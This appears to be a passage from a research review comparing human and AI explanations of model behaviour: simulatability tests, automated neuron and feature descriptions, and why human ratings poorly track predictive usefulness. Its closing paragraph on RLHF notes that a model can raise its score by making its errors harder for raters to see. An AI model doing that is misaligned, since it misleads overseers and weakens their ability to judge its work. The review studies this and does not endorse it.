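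The share of the gain retained by another model's explanations also depends on which model writes them. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each writing explanations for the other, at four levels of reasoning effort. Self-explanations had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.9 points, and the other model's explanations retained 72% to 90% of the gain. The lowest share was for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but that result has a wide margin of error. More reasoning did not steadily increase the advantage.

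### What the swap suggests about human outsiders

Mayne and colleagues did not test human-written explanations. Unlike a person who sets out to explain a model, each outside model answered the question itself and gave reasons for its own answer, without being asked to explain GPT-5.2 or Claude. The researchers then reused those reasons. The human equivalent is a doctor who happens to reach the same diagnosis as the model and gives her own reasons for it.

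If the doctor's reasons resembled the model's as closely as other models' reasons do, her explanation would be nearly as useful as the model's own. But her reasons may well be less similar, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text. The predictors in this test were also language models. The doctor would also disagree with the model fairly often, since the explained models were right between 39% and 68% of the time on average on the six datasets with correct answers. When she disagreed, she would have to defend a diagnosis she thought was wrong, or the question would have to be left out of the test.

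A person who had studied the model could do better than either. The outside models never saw how the explained model answered other questions, so an informed outsider could exceed the 88% to 95% range.

One experiment in *Would this change your answer?* suggests that such information can make up for the lack of inside access. The experiment trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. Both learned from the same 23,944 examples of how Qwen had reacted to edits. Qwen was no better than Llama at predicting Qwen, and Llama likewise had no advantage when the roles were reversed. The models gave yes/no predictions and did not write explanations. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question is not settled.

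Researchers could add human-written explanations to the test by Mayne and colleagues without changing its instructions, which already present the explanations as the words of a doctor or an analyst.

### When the reader has already seen ten answers

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, gave the predictor more information and set a harder test for the explanations. GPT-4 saw a model's answers to ten questions and had to predict its answer to an eleventh. Each of the ten answers came with an explanation in one condition but not in the control condition, and the eleventh question never had one. An explanation could therefore help only if it added something to ten examples of the model's behaviour.

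The models being explained were Flan-Alpaca, with 3 billion parameters, and Vicuna, with 7 billion. They answered yes/no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question was a scenario with five gaps, which a program filled with different phrases. The test questions included phrases that had not appeared in the examples. Mills and colleagues kept only the scenarios whose answers were hardest for a simple statistical model to predict.

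GPT-4 estimated the probability that the model would answer yes. If the true probability is y and the estimate is ŷ, the error on that question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = y · log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

It is zero for a perfect estimate and grows as the estimate gets worse. The table gives the average over all topics.

| Explanations of the ten answers | Error for Flan-Alpaca | Error for Vicuna |
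|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A similar question that the model answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The words with the most attention inside the model | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words with the most influence by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control. The error was higher with Vicuna's own explanations, but nearly all of the difference comes from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

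To check whether this was because GPT-4 could not use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula that gave a weight to each of the five phrases. They then designed explanations of the formula by hand. A vague description of which phrases mattered most, and in which direction, reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30. The exact weights reduced it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could clearly use a good explanation. The people who designed these explanations knew exactly how the formula worked, and their explanations helped far more than the language models' self-explanations did. But a formula with five weights is much easier to describe than a language model.

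Ten people, who worked 40 hours each, made the same kind of prediction for questions from five of the topics. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped them either, although the models' own explanations helped on hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than the ten people in almost every condition.

Several differences could explain why Mayne and colleagues found gains and Mills and colleagues did not. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna were weak models even in 2023, and the smallest models in the later study gave some of the least useful explanations. Ten answers may already give the predictor most of the information an explanation could add. The follow-up profiles in the later study were also much closer to the question the model had explained.

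*Would this change your answer?* may have found no gain for another reason, which is that it deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They found this cause by experiment, and a reader could hardly guess it from the conversation.

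### Self-generated rationales against highlighted evidence

After their test with students, Hong and Roth ran a larger one in which language models were the only predictors. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the models being explained were three open-weight models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini received a passage, a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and predicted the model's answer to the second question. The test used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

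The model wrote some of the explanations itself, either as a chain of thought or as a short justification written after the answer. Others were verbalized feature attributions. For these, an algorithm changes parts of the passage and ranks them by their influence on the model's answer. A template then puts the result into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In one version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence in more natural English.

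The table shows by how many percentage points each explanation raised the share of second answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and individual words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
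| Individual words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The template with the most influential sentence improved predictions three to five times as much as the model's own post-hoc explanation. Rewriting the evidence as smoother prose removed most of that benefit. The algorithm is separate from the model it was explaining, but unlike the outside models in the swap test, it used experiments on that model. This gives some support to the idea that a person who studies a model could explain it better than the model explains itself.

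Chain of thought did best by a wide margin, and the ranking was similar when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama. But both questions concern the same passage, so a chain of thought about the first can come close to answering the second. In one published example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought states that the passage does not mention this office, only one of Western Medicine. After reading it, GPT-5 mini correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. The explanation helped because it included a fact about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answer.

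The researchers used one model's chain of thought to predict another model's behaviour. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when predicting Llama itself and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. Because about three quarters of the benefit carried over, the researchers conclude that most of it comes from information about the task.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models. The explanations these models wrote for users helped predictors more than their raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long. A patient profile contains few hidden facts for a chain of thought to reveal, and the length of the chain of thought may make the deciding factor harder to find.

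### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues raise the most serious objection to tests of this kind, that simulators mostly solve the task themselves. They have other evidence for this besides the high scores without explanations.

The systems being explained were classifiers that sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment, news by subject and short texts by emotion. In the main tests, a simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, usually with explanations, and then predicted its outputs on 20 other texts that had no explanations. Some explanations listed concepts, groups of related words that stand for patterns inside the classifier. Others gave word weights or a written rationale. Small language models wrote the rationales, so these explanations also came from outside the classifier.

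Concepts generally added one to three points for three of the four simulators, and rationales did not reliably add anything. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most explanations.

The problem is clearest with the IMDB film reviews, about half of which the classifier mislabelled. Given only the task and the class names, every simulator matched the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, because the simulators were labelling the reviews correctly rather than imitating the classifier.

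The quality of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The simulator scored 0.712 with either set of concepts.

Hiding the class names prevents this but rewards explanations that reveal them. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation they call classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. When the names are visible, it explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon", and it improved the score by only 0.002. When the names are hidden, it links "Class_0" to "surgeon", and the simulator can solve the task as before.

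When the class names were hidden, classes-as-concepts beat the best genuine method by 0.022 and beat giving no explanation by 0.138, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. Deleting the class names from explanations would not solve the problem, because a concept such as "Dentistry, teeth" also reveals the class.

The study by Mayne and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Their predictors make every prediction both with and without the explanation, so NSG doesn't count what they can work out alone. Solving the task correctly would not help them much either, because the explained models were often wrong. An explanation also can't raise NSG by decoding hidden labels, because the labels are in plain words and the predictor sees the model's first answer in both conditions.

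The baseline does not show how an explanation helped. If an explanation teaches the predictor something about diabetes, it may judge the next patient more as the explained model does, and NSG counts this as a gain. Another model's explanation can teach the same facts, so only the 5% to 12% of the gain that other models' explanations failed to match in the swap test is clearly specific to the explained model. The rest could come from reasons the models share, from general knowledge, or from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting a change.

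A low NSG is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have contained little information or the predictor may have ignored it. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators could not rely on solving the task themselves. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger predictors may make better use of explanations. However, Mayne and colleagues used stronger predictors and found smaller gains, and the students who read GPT-4's explanations gained only about two points.

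## Human and AI descriptions of single neurons

Researchers sometimes have a person and a language model describe the same part of a model, then test both descriptions on the same predictions. Both writers are outsiders who have studied the system, like the person who described the made-up classifier, and neither is explaining their own answer. This makes the comparison fairer than the one Chen and colleagues made between people and GPT-4.

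The part of the model being described is usually a neuron. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons computes one number, called its activation, for every token. One neuron might have a high activation on reinforcement learning terms and an activation near zero on everything else. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons.

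### From a neuron to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later studies adapt:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. A person or a language model looks at these excerpts and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
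3. A simulator reads the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the new text is "Essays are due on Friday". The numbers and both descriptions here are made up:

| | Essays | are | due | on | Friday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
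| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "phrases that state a deadline" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 |

With aₜ for the actual activation on token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the score is

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

For the first description, the predicted and actual activations both average 4, so r = 72 / √(88 · 64) ≈ 0.96. The second description gets "Friday" roughly right but misses "due", where the activation is highest. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so halving them all would not change it.

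Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, scored descriptions of each neuron on 20 excerpts with very high activations and 5 random ones. The random excerpts penalize descriptions that are too broad. But because there are only 5, the score is a poor measure of how well a description fits text that activates the neuron only weakly.

### AI-written descriptions overtake human ones

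In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of neurons than human contractors did. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, and also acted as the simulator. Its descriptions scored 0.151 on average, and about one in 300 reached 0.8. OpenAI's summary of the work doesn't give the human score or the number of neurons the contractors described.

The ranking had reversed by October 2024, when Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce compared human and AI descriptions of 100 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Four experts each described a few neurons, and the one who scored best, a co-author of the study, then wrote all the human descriptions used in the comparison. A version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had trained for the task wrote the AI descriptions, and the simulator was a specially trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The AI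 descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the AI description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The expert tried about three descriptions per neuron and could see the simulator's score and revise, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 and kept the best. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from having more attempts. For one neuron, five AI descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and only the best identified the word fragments that activate it, such as "ab" and "LAB". The AI descriptions cost only about 4.6 cents per neuron, however, whereas the expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours.

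An earlier method called SASC also described units in Google's BERT model better than humans did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that SASC scores descriptions without a simulator. A language model writes new text to fit the description, and researchers measure how much that text raises the unit's activation.

Researchers have since partly moved on from single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They often describe features instead, which they find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given token. Each number is the activation of one feature, which ideally has a single meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five new ways to score descriptions of features, two of which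 are now common. In detection, the simulator judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features, defines fuzzing as a test in which the simulator judges whether the highlighted tokens activate the feature.

Parkhamchuk and Payne used both scores in *Automating interpretability with agents*, a project that began in autumn 2025. Interpretability researchers described 27 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They could test their own prompts and artificially raise or lower a feature to see how the model's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two sets of AI descriptions. For one set, it used a program called Delphi to write descriptions directly from example texts. For the other, it worked as an agent, running experiments and revising its descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the simulator.

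| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, as an agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

### Does the simulator favour AI writing?

The experts in this project scored only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. One feature responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human description was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". It scored 59%.

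The human description covers everything in Delphi's, so a competent reader should predict about as well with it, unless "thus far" and "to date" were common in the non-activating passages. More likely, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to apply the longer description. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think qualifications confuse the simulator. They add that the experts tried to cover weak activations, which make up more than 98% of all activations and look much less tidy than the strongest ones.

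The experts and the agent also had different aims. The experts tried to meet five criteria for a good description, including edge cases and effects on the model's output. The agent could check its score and revise, and its descriptions shifted towards the style that scored well. The gap was far smaller in the Transluce study, where the human expert could also see the score.

That study has its own bias because the researchers trained the simulator on AI-written descriptions similar to those it later scored. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training. The AI descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ before). Some bias remains, because the researchers had used the original simulator to pick the best of the 25 AI descriptions, and because language models may share habits of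 phrasing that people don't.

In OpenAI's 2023 study, GPT-4 both wrote descriptions and acted as the simulator, which should have biased the scores towards its own descriptions. The human-written ones still scored higher, so such a bias doesn't always determine the result.

Some researchers now use a simulator from a different family than the model that wrote the descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each described features of GPT-2, and each predicted activations from the other's descriptions. This prevents a model from evaluating its own descriptions, but it can't reveal a preference that all language models share. The test also included no human-written descriptions.

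Simulators can also take shortcuts here, as in the classifier tests by Poché and colleagues. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a simple rule judged fuzzing items for 500 GPT-2 features by checking only whether the middle token was highlighted. Its accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. A simulator that used this cue would do equally well with any description. The shortcut would therefore hide differences between writers rather than favour one of them, so it can't explain why the human experts scored so low.

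### People as simulators

The best way to check a simulator's ranking of explanations is to have people make the predictions. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) did this for neurons in three image-processing networks in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their agent, MAIA, is a GPT-4 model with vision that runs its own experiments, in which it can find the images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones, and edit them to test a guess. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of the 100 neurons that MAIA described in each network.

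In the main test, GPT-4 read each description and chose, from a shared list of image captions, seven that should activate the neuron strongly and seven that shouldn't. The researchers used an image generator to turn the captions into images and measured how strongly the images activated the neuron.

In a second test, people read a description and saw four sets of real images, one of which strongly activated the neuron. They had to pick that set, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten people did each task, for 25 neurons per network.

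| Network | GPT-4 chose the captions: activation with MAIA's / human descriptions | People chose the images: accuracy with MAIA's / human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.50 / 4.15 | 78.5% / 85.5% |
| DINO | 1.93 / 1.97 | 67.4% / 81.2% |
| CLIP | 3.41 / 3.29 | 65.2% / 69.6% |

The human descriptions scored higher than the AI ones on all three networks when people were the simulators, but clearly higher on only one when GPT-4 was the simulator. The published margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so the only lead with human simulators that is clear on its own is the 14-point lead on DINO. With GPT-4 as the simulator, there was almost no difference on that network.

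We would expect this if GPT-4 understood MAIA's wording better than people did, but it isn't proof, because the two tests used different images and measured different things. MAIA is also old by now. A current model might write descriptions that are more useful to people, but nobody appears to have repeated this test with one.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built artificial neurons that respond to known features, such as stripes. Human judges found MAIA's description closer to the known feature than an expert's in 53% of comparisons. The judges did not use the descriptions to predict activations.

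In a newer study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two features of an image model and then predict activations from their own descriptions. A Gemma model did both tasks too, using captions instead of the images. Gemma scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on a feature for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Most of the people had correctly named branches and water, so their lower scores probably came more from predicting than from describing. The scores therefore can't show whose descriptions were better. A fair test would have people and Gemma each predict from both sets of descriptions.

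In other recent studies, people saw only AI-written descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the combined predictions of five medical experts were right for 27 of 30 passages, although the researchers had drawn the neurons from those with the best automatic scores. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators chose which of two texts activated a feature, and were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average. These results show that people can use model-written descriptions, but neither study included human-written ones, so we can't tell whether those would have been more useful.

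### Predicting a neuron is not predicting an answer

Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates can leave its effect on the model unknown. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would get a perfect score in both cases, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model would do if the neuron stopped working.

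Bills and colleagues had a second score that comes closer to the model's behaviour. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − D_predicted / D_average

D_predicted is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when the predicted activations replace the real ones. D_average is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A score of 1 means the predictions preserve the model's output exactly, and 0 means they do no better than the average. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

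*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions from the OpenAI study by intervening on the neurons. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had many errors, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

Scores based on activations can also penalize a writer for describing a neuron's or feature's effect. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by what they make the model write next. For one of these, the human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications, and scored 55% on detection. Delphi described the input instead and scored 85.5%. The human description could be more useful for predicting the model's output, but detection doesn't test that.

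Rott Shaham and colleagues ran an experiment more closely tied to a model's answers, using a network that classified dogs by breed. Each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background during training, but the backgrounds changed in the test. MAIA examined 50 neurons from the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 got 83.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random. Unlike neurons in earlier layers, last-layer neurons feed directly into the network's answer. The experiment measured the classifier's accuracy, not whether anyone could predict its mistakes, and no person picked neurons for comparison.

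## Whether people's ratings pick out the explanations that help

Many studies compare human and model explanations by asking people which they prefer. This is quicker than having people predict a model's answers, and model explanations often do well in these comparisons. But in the studies that measured both ratings and predictions, the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations improved predictions.

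### Which author people prefer

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, questions with their correct answers and had it explain the answers. Crowd workers then compared each explanation with one that a person had written for the dataset. GPT-3's prompt included 8 to 24 sample explanations, which came from the dataset in one version of the test and from the researchers in the other. Each row of the table covers 250 items:

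| Human explanations from | Samples in GPT-3's prompt by | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Crowd workers | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

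With the researchers' samples, people strongly preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E, were about evenly split between GPT-3's and ECQA's, and preferred e-SNLI's to GPT-3's. But CoS-E is a weak baseline. About a fifth of the explanations in the version used for this comparison are stock phrases unrelated to the question, which is why Hase and colleagues chose an earlier version for the LAS study.

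One question asks what results from applying for a job, and the correct choice is "being employed". The CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three judges preferred GPT-3's explanation to the CoS-E one, and two preferred it to the ECQA one. GPT-3's sentence is grammatical, but it does little more than restate the question and the answer.

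Wiegreffe and colleagues also had people rate separate qualities of each explanation and say whether it was acceptable overall. Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). GPT-3 scored higher than the human writers on grammar but gave less new information than ECQA or e-SNLI, so its main weakness barely affected people's approval.

These preferences don't show whether the explanations help anyone predict GPT-3. The researchers supplied the correct answers because they had found it hard in pilot studies to avoid bias against explanations of answers they disagreed with. GPT-3 could write competitive explanations even for questions it had answered incorrectly, and a reader of such an explanation would wrongly expect GPT-3 to give the correct answer.

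Later studies of preference found similar results. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) describes a study where people sometimes preferred a language model's explanations to an expert's, often because the model's were more concise. In another study, language models' answers to programming questions often contained errors, but some users still preferred them because they were well written.

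### Ratings and predictions of the same explanations

In the LAS study's rating test, crowd workers saw 200 items from each dataset, each with five answers and explanations in random order. One explanation was human-written and the other four came from the T5 designs. The instructions presented all five as other people's work, and workers answered the question "Does this explanation tell me why they picked their answer?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Hase and colleagues removed workers who gave high ratings to explanations that clearly contradicted their answers, which left 902 sets of ratings.

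The table groups explanations by how they affected the T5 simulator's prediction and gives the average rating for each group. The simulator predicted human labels from human explanations and each T5 design's answers from that design's explanations.

| Explanations | Hurt the prediction | No change | Helped the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CommonsenseQA, non-leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
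| SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In every row, the explanations that made no difference got the highest average rating. Among non-leaking explanations, those that helped were rated slightly lower than those that hurt, but these differences are well within the margins of error. The averages combine ratings of human-written and model-generated explanations, so they don't show which kind the raters preferred.

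The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. In a regression, giving it away added 0.21 points to the rating on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI (p < 0.001 for both). Ratings were also higher when the simulator predicted correctly from the question and explanation together, but this was significant only on SNLI. Those correct predictions include many that the simulator would have made without the explanation. The ratings were therefore somewhat related to how predictable an answer was, but not to how much the explanation helped the simulator predict it.

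*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* takes it as established that simulatability correlates positively with people's judgements of usefulness. It therefore estimates how useful explanations are to people by measuring how much the explanations improve a trained model's predictions. In the LAS study, that kind of improvement did not track people's ratings.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that the raters could see the answer. A person who knows the answer can easily judge whether an explanation fits it, but not whether they would have predicted it without the explanation.

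Chen and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with how well the explanations helped people predict the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question, people rated the plausibility of four explanations, a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation from each model. Across the four explanations, plausibility had almost no correlation with simulation precision (0.012 by Pearson's measure and 0.021 by Spearman's, which uses ranks). Raters agreed with each other much more closely (0.388 and 0.376).

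A standard correction shows roughly how much noise could be hiding:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of precision)

If we take 0.388 as the reliability of the ratings and assume the precision scores have no noise, correcting for noise raises the Pearson correlation only from 0.012 to about 0.02. The precision scores are noisy too, because each one depends on only a few follow-up questions. But even if their reliability were as low as 0.1, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.06. Noise is therefore unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship between ratings and precision. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more useful for prediction.

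However, all four explanations came from fluent models, and average precision on StrategyQA differed by only about seven points between the best and the worst. The result therefore shows only that people couldn't rank competent explanations by how well they predict the model's behaviour. People might still notice a very bad one. Nobody rated the human-written explanations.

Hase and Bansal asked the students who predicted their classifiers' outputs to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the non-verbal explanations showed the system's reasons. On census records, LIME had the highest average rating (5.36) and was the only method that significantly improved predictions. The composite method came second (5.10) but barely improved them. The prototype method had the lowest rating on these records (4.20), although it was the only one with a significant gain in the counterfactual test, which combined both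 kinds of data.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate individual predictions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. The study was too small to rule out a useful relationship. If the true figure were near the top of those ranges, an explanation rated three points higher would go with about 15 percentage points more accuracy.

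People can also prefer human-written explanations to model-generated ones when there is no clear difference in how well the two help them predict behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of simulated rescue agents.

### Help with finding the right answer

Other researchers measure whether explanations help people solve the task themselves. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two T5 models. They counted an explanation as useful if it changed the majority answer of five people from wrong to right. Only about 18% of explanations did so on StrategyQA, and 15% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

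These figures understate the benefit, because an explanation can't correct an answer that is already right. On StrategyQA, people were right both before and after reading the explanation in 47% of cases, wrong afterwards in 35%, and went from wrong to right in the remaining 18%. Even if all of the 35% had also been wrong beforehand, people would have corrected about a third of their wrong answers after reading the explanations.

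Joshi and colleagues also asked people to judge eight properties of the explanations, including grammar, factual accuracy and new information. No single property or pair of properties was enough to identify the useful explanations. A combination of six had a small positive association with usefulness. One of the two properties it excluded was whether the explanation supported the model's answer.

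That property is much more important for predicting the model. One StrategyQA question asks whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, and the correct answer is no. The model's explanation is that Atkins has recorded with 50 Cent and has a reputation for being a good friend. This misleads a person who wants the right answer, but if the model answered yes, it would help someone trying to predict the model's answer.

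Joshi and colleagues then tested people on new questions related to the ones explained. StrategyQA's human-written explanations improved people's answers more than any model's explanations did. This is probably partly because the human explanations always support the correct answer, whereas GPT-3 got only 60% of these yes/no questions right.

High ratings didn't guarantee better learning in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) either, although there the raters were language models. People who read the highly rated model-written explanations didn't learn a strategy any better than people who worked it out for themselves. Short expert explanations that focused on the main decision rule did help learners who started out stronger. These are exploratory findings from subgroups. The rating criteria didn't penalize unnecessary complexity, which may be why the long, well-organized model explanations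 scored so well.

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) measured how much explanations helped a BERT classifier find the correct answer. They compared two versions of GPT-2, one that only wrote explanations and one that also learned to answer the questions. On ECQA, human raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first model's explanations and 10.7% of the second's. But classifiers trained on the two sets had almost equal accuracy, 46.0% and 46.8%.

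Kunz and colleagues suspect that even false or irrelevant explanations can contain useful hints. For example, one question asks how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and one of the wrong choices is "painful memories". The lower-rated model responded to this choice with an irrelevant sentence about people who fear being embarrassed. A person would rate that sentence badly, but the mention of embarrassment could still help the classifier pick a better choice.

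### When ratings are still informative

Ratings are more informative when explanations differ greatly in quality. In the same study, raters found valid reasoning in 49% of the human-written ECQA explanations, far more than in either model's explanations, and the classifier reached 94.5% accuracy with the human-written ones. Leakage probably accounts for part of that accuracy, since some ECQA explanations of wrong choices only say that the choice is incorrect. *Investigating the Benefits of Free Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that explanations written by T5 were worse than crowd workers' explanations for training models and did not help people understand a model's decisions.

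People can probably also recognize many explanations that argue for the wrong answer. Nobody rated the forced explanations in Chen and colleagues' study, but each one defended an incorrect answer, so raters who checked the facts would have had good reason to mark it down. Ratings are therefore useful for removing incoherent or contradictory explanations before a prediction test. They are also the right measure when the aim is an explanation that people find clear or pleasant to read.

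Ratings are much less useful for comparing fluent explanations that all support the given answer. People may prefer a model's explanation because it is more grammatical or makes the answer more obvious, but neither quality helps a reader predict the model's next answer. Raters preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's human-written ones by a wide margin, yet an earlier version of those human explanations had the highest LAS on CommonsenseQA in the 2020 study. This is only suggestive, because the two tests involved different models and the human explanations were helping to predict human labels rather than a model's answers. A direct test would have people rate human and model explanations of the same language model's answers and also use them to predict its next answers.

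## How training makes explanations inform or mislead

Developers use human approval both to grade models and to train them. Approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model, so a model trained to win approval may write quite different explanations from one trained to be predictable. Researchers have tried several other training signals, and each fails in a different way.

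### Imitating what people write

The T5 designs in the 2020 LAS study learned to explain by imitating crowd workers' explanations, all of which support the correct answer. When a T5 model answers wrongly, such an explanation supports an answer the model did not give. The rationalizing designs can avoid this because they learn to fit the explanation to a given answer, but MT-RE generates its explanation from the question alone.

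Imitation can mislead readers even when the model is right. If the made-up classifier learned to explain from e-SNLI, it would give the sensible reason a crowd worker would write and leave out its own rule about the word "sleeping". The training would not correct this, because it compares the explanation with a crowd worker's text, not with the classifier's behaviour.

Models may also copy the human habit of giving away the answer in their explanations. Hase and colleagues suspect that models learn from the label leaked in human explanations instead of the rest of their content. This could be why human explanations did not significantly improve the T5's accuracy when the researchers used them only as extra training data.

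### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second network learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the model to produce outputs that this network scores highly. If the raters often miss certain errors, the model can raise its score by making those errors harder to see instead of making fewer of them.

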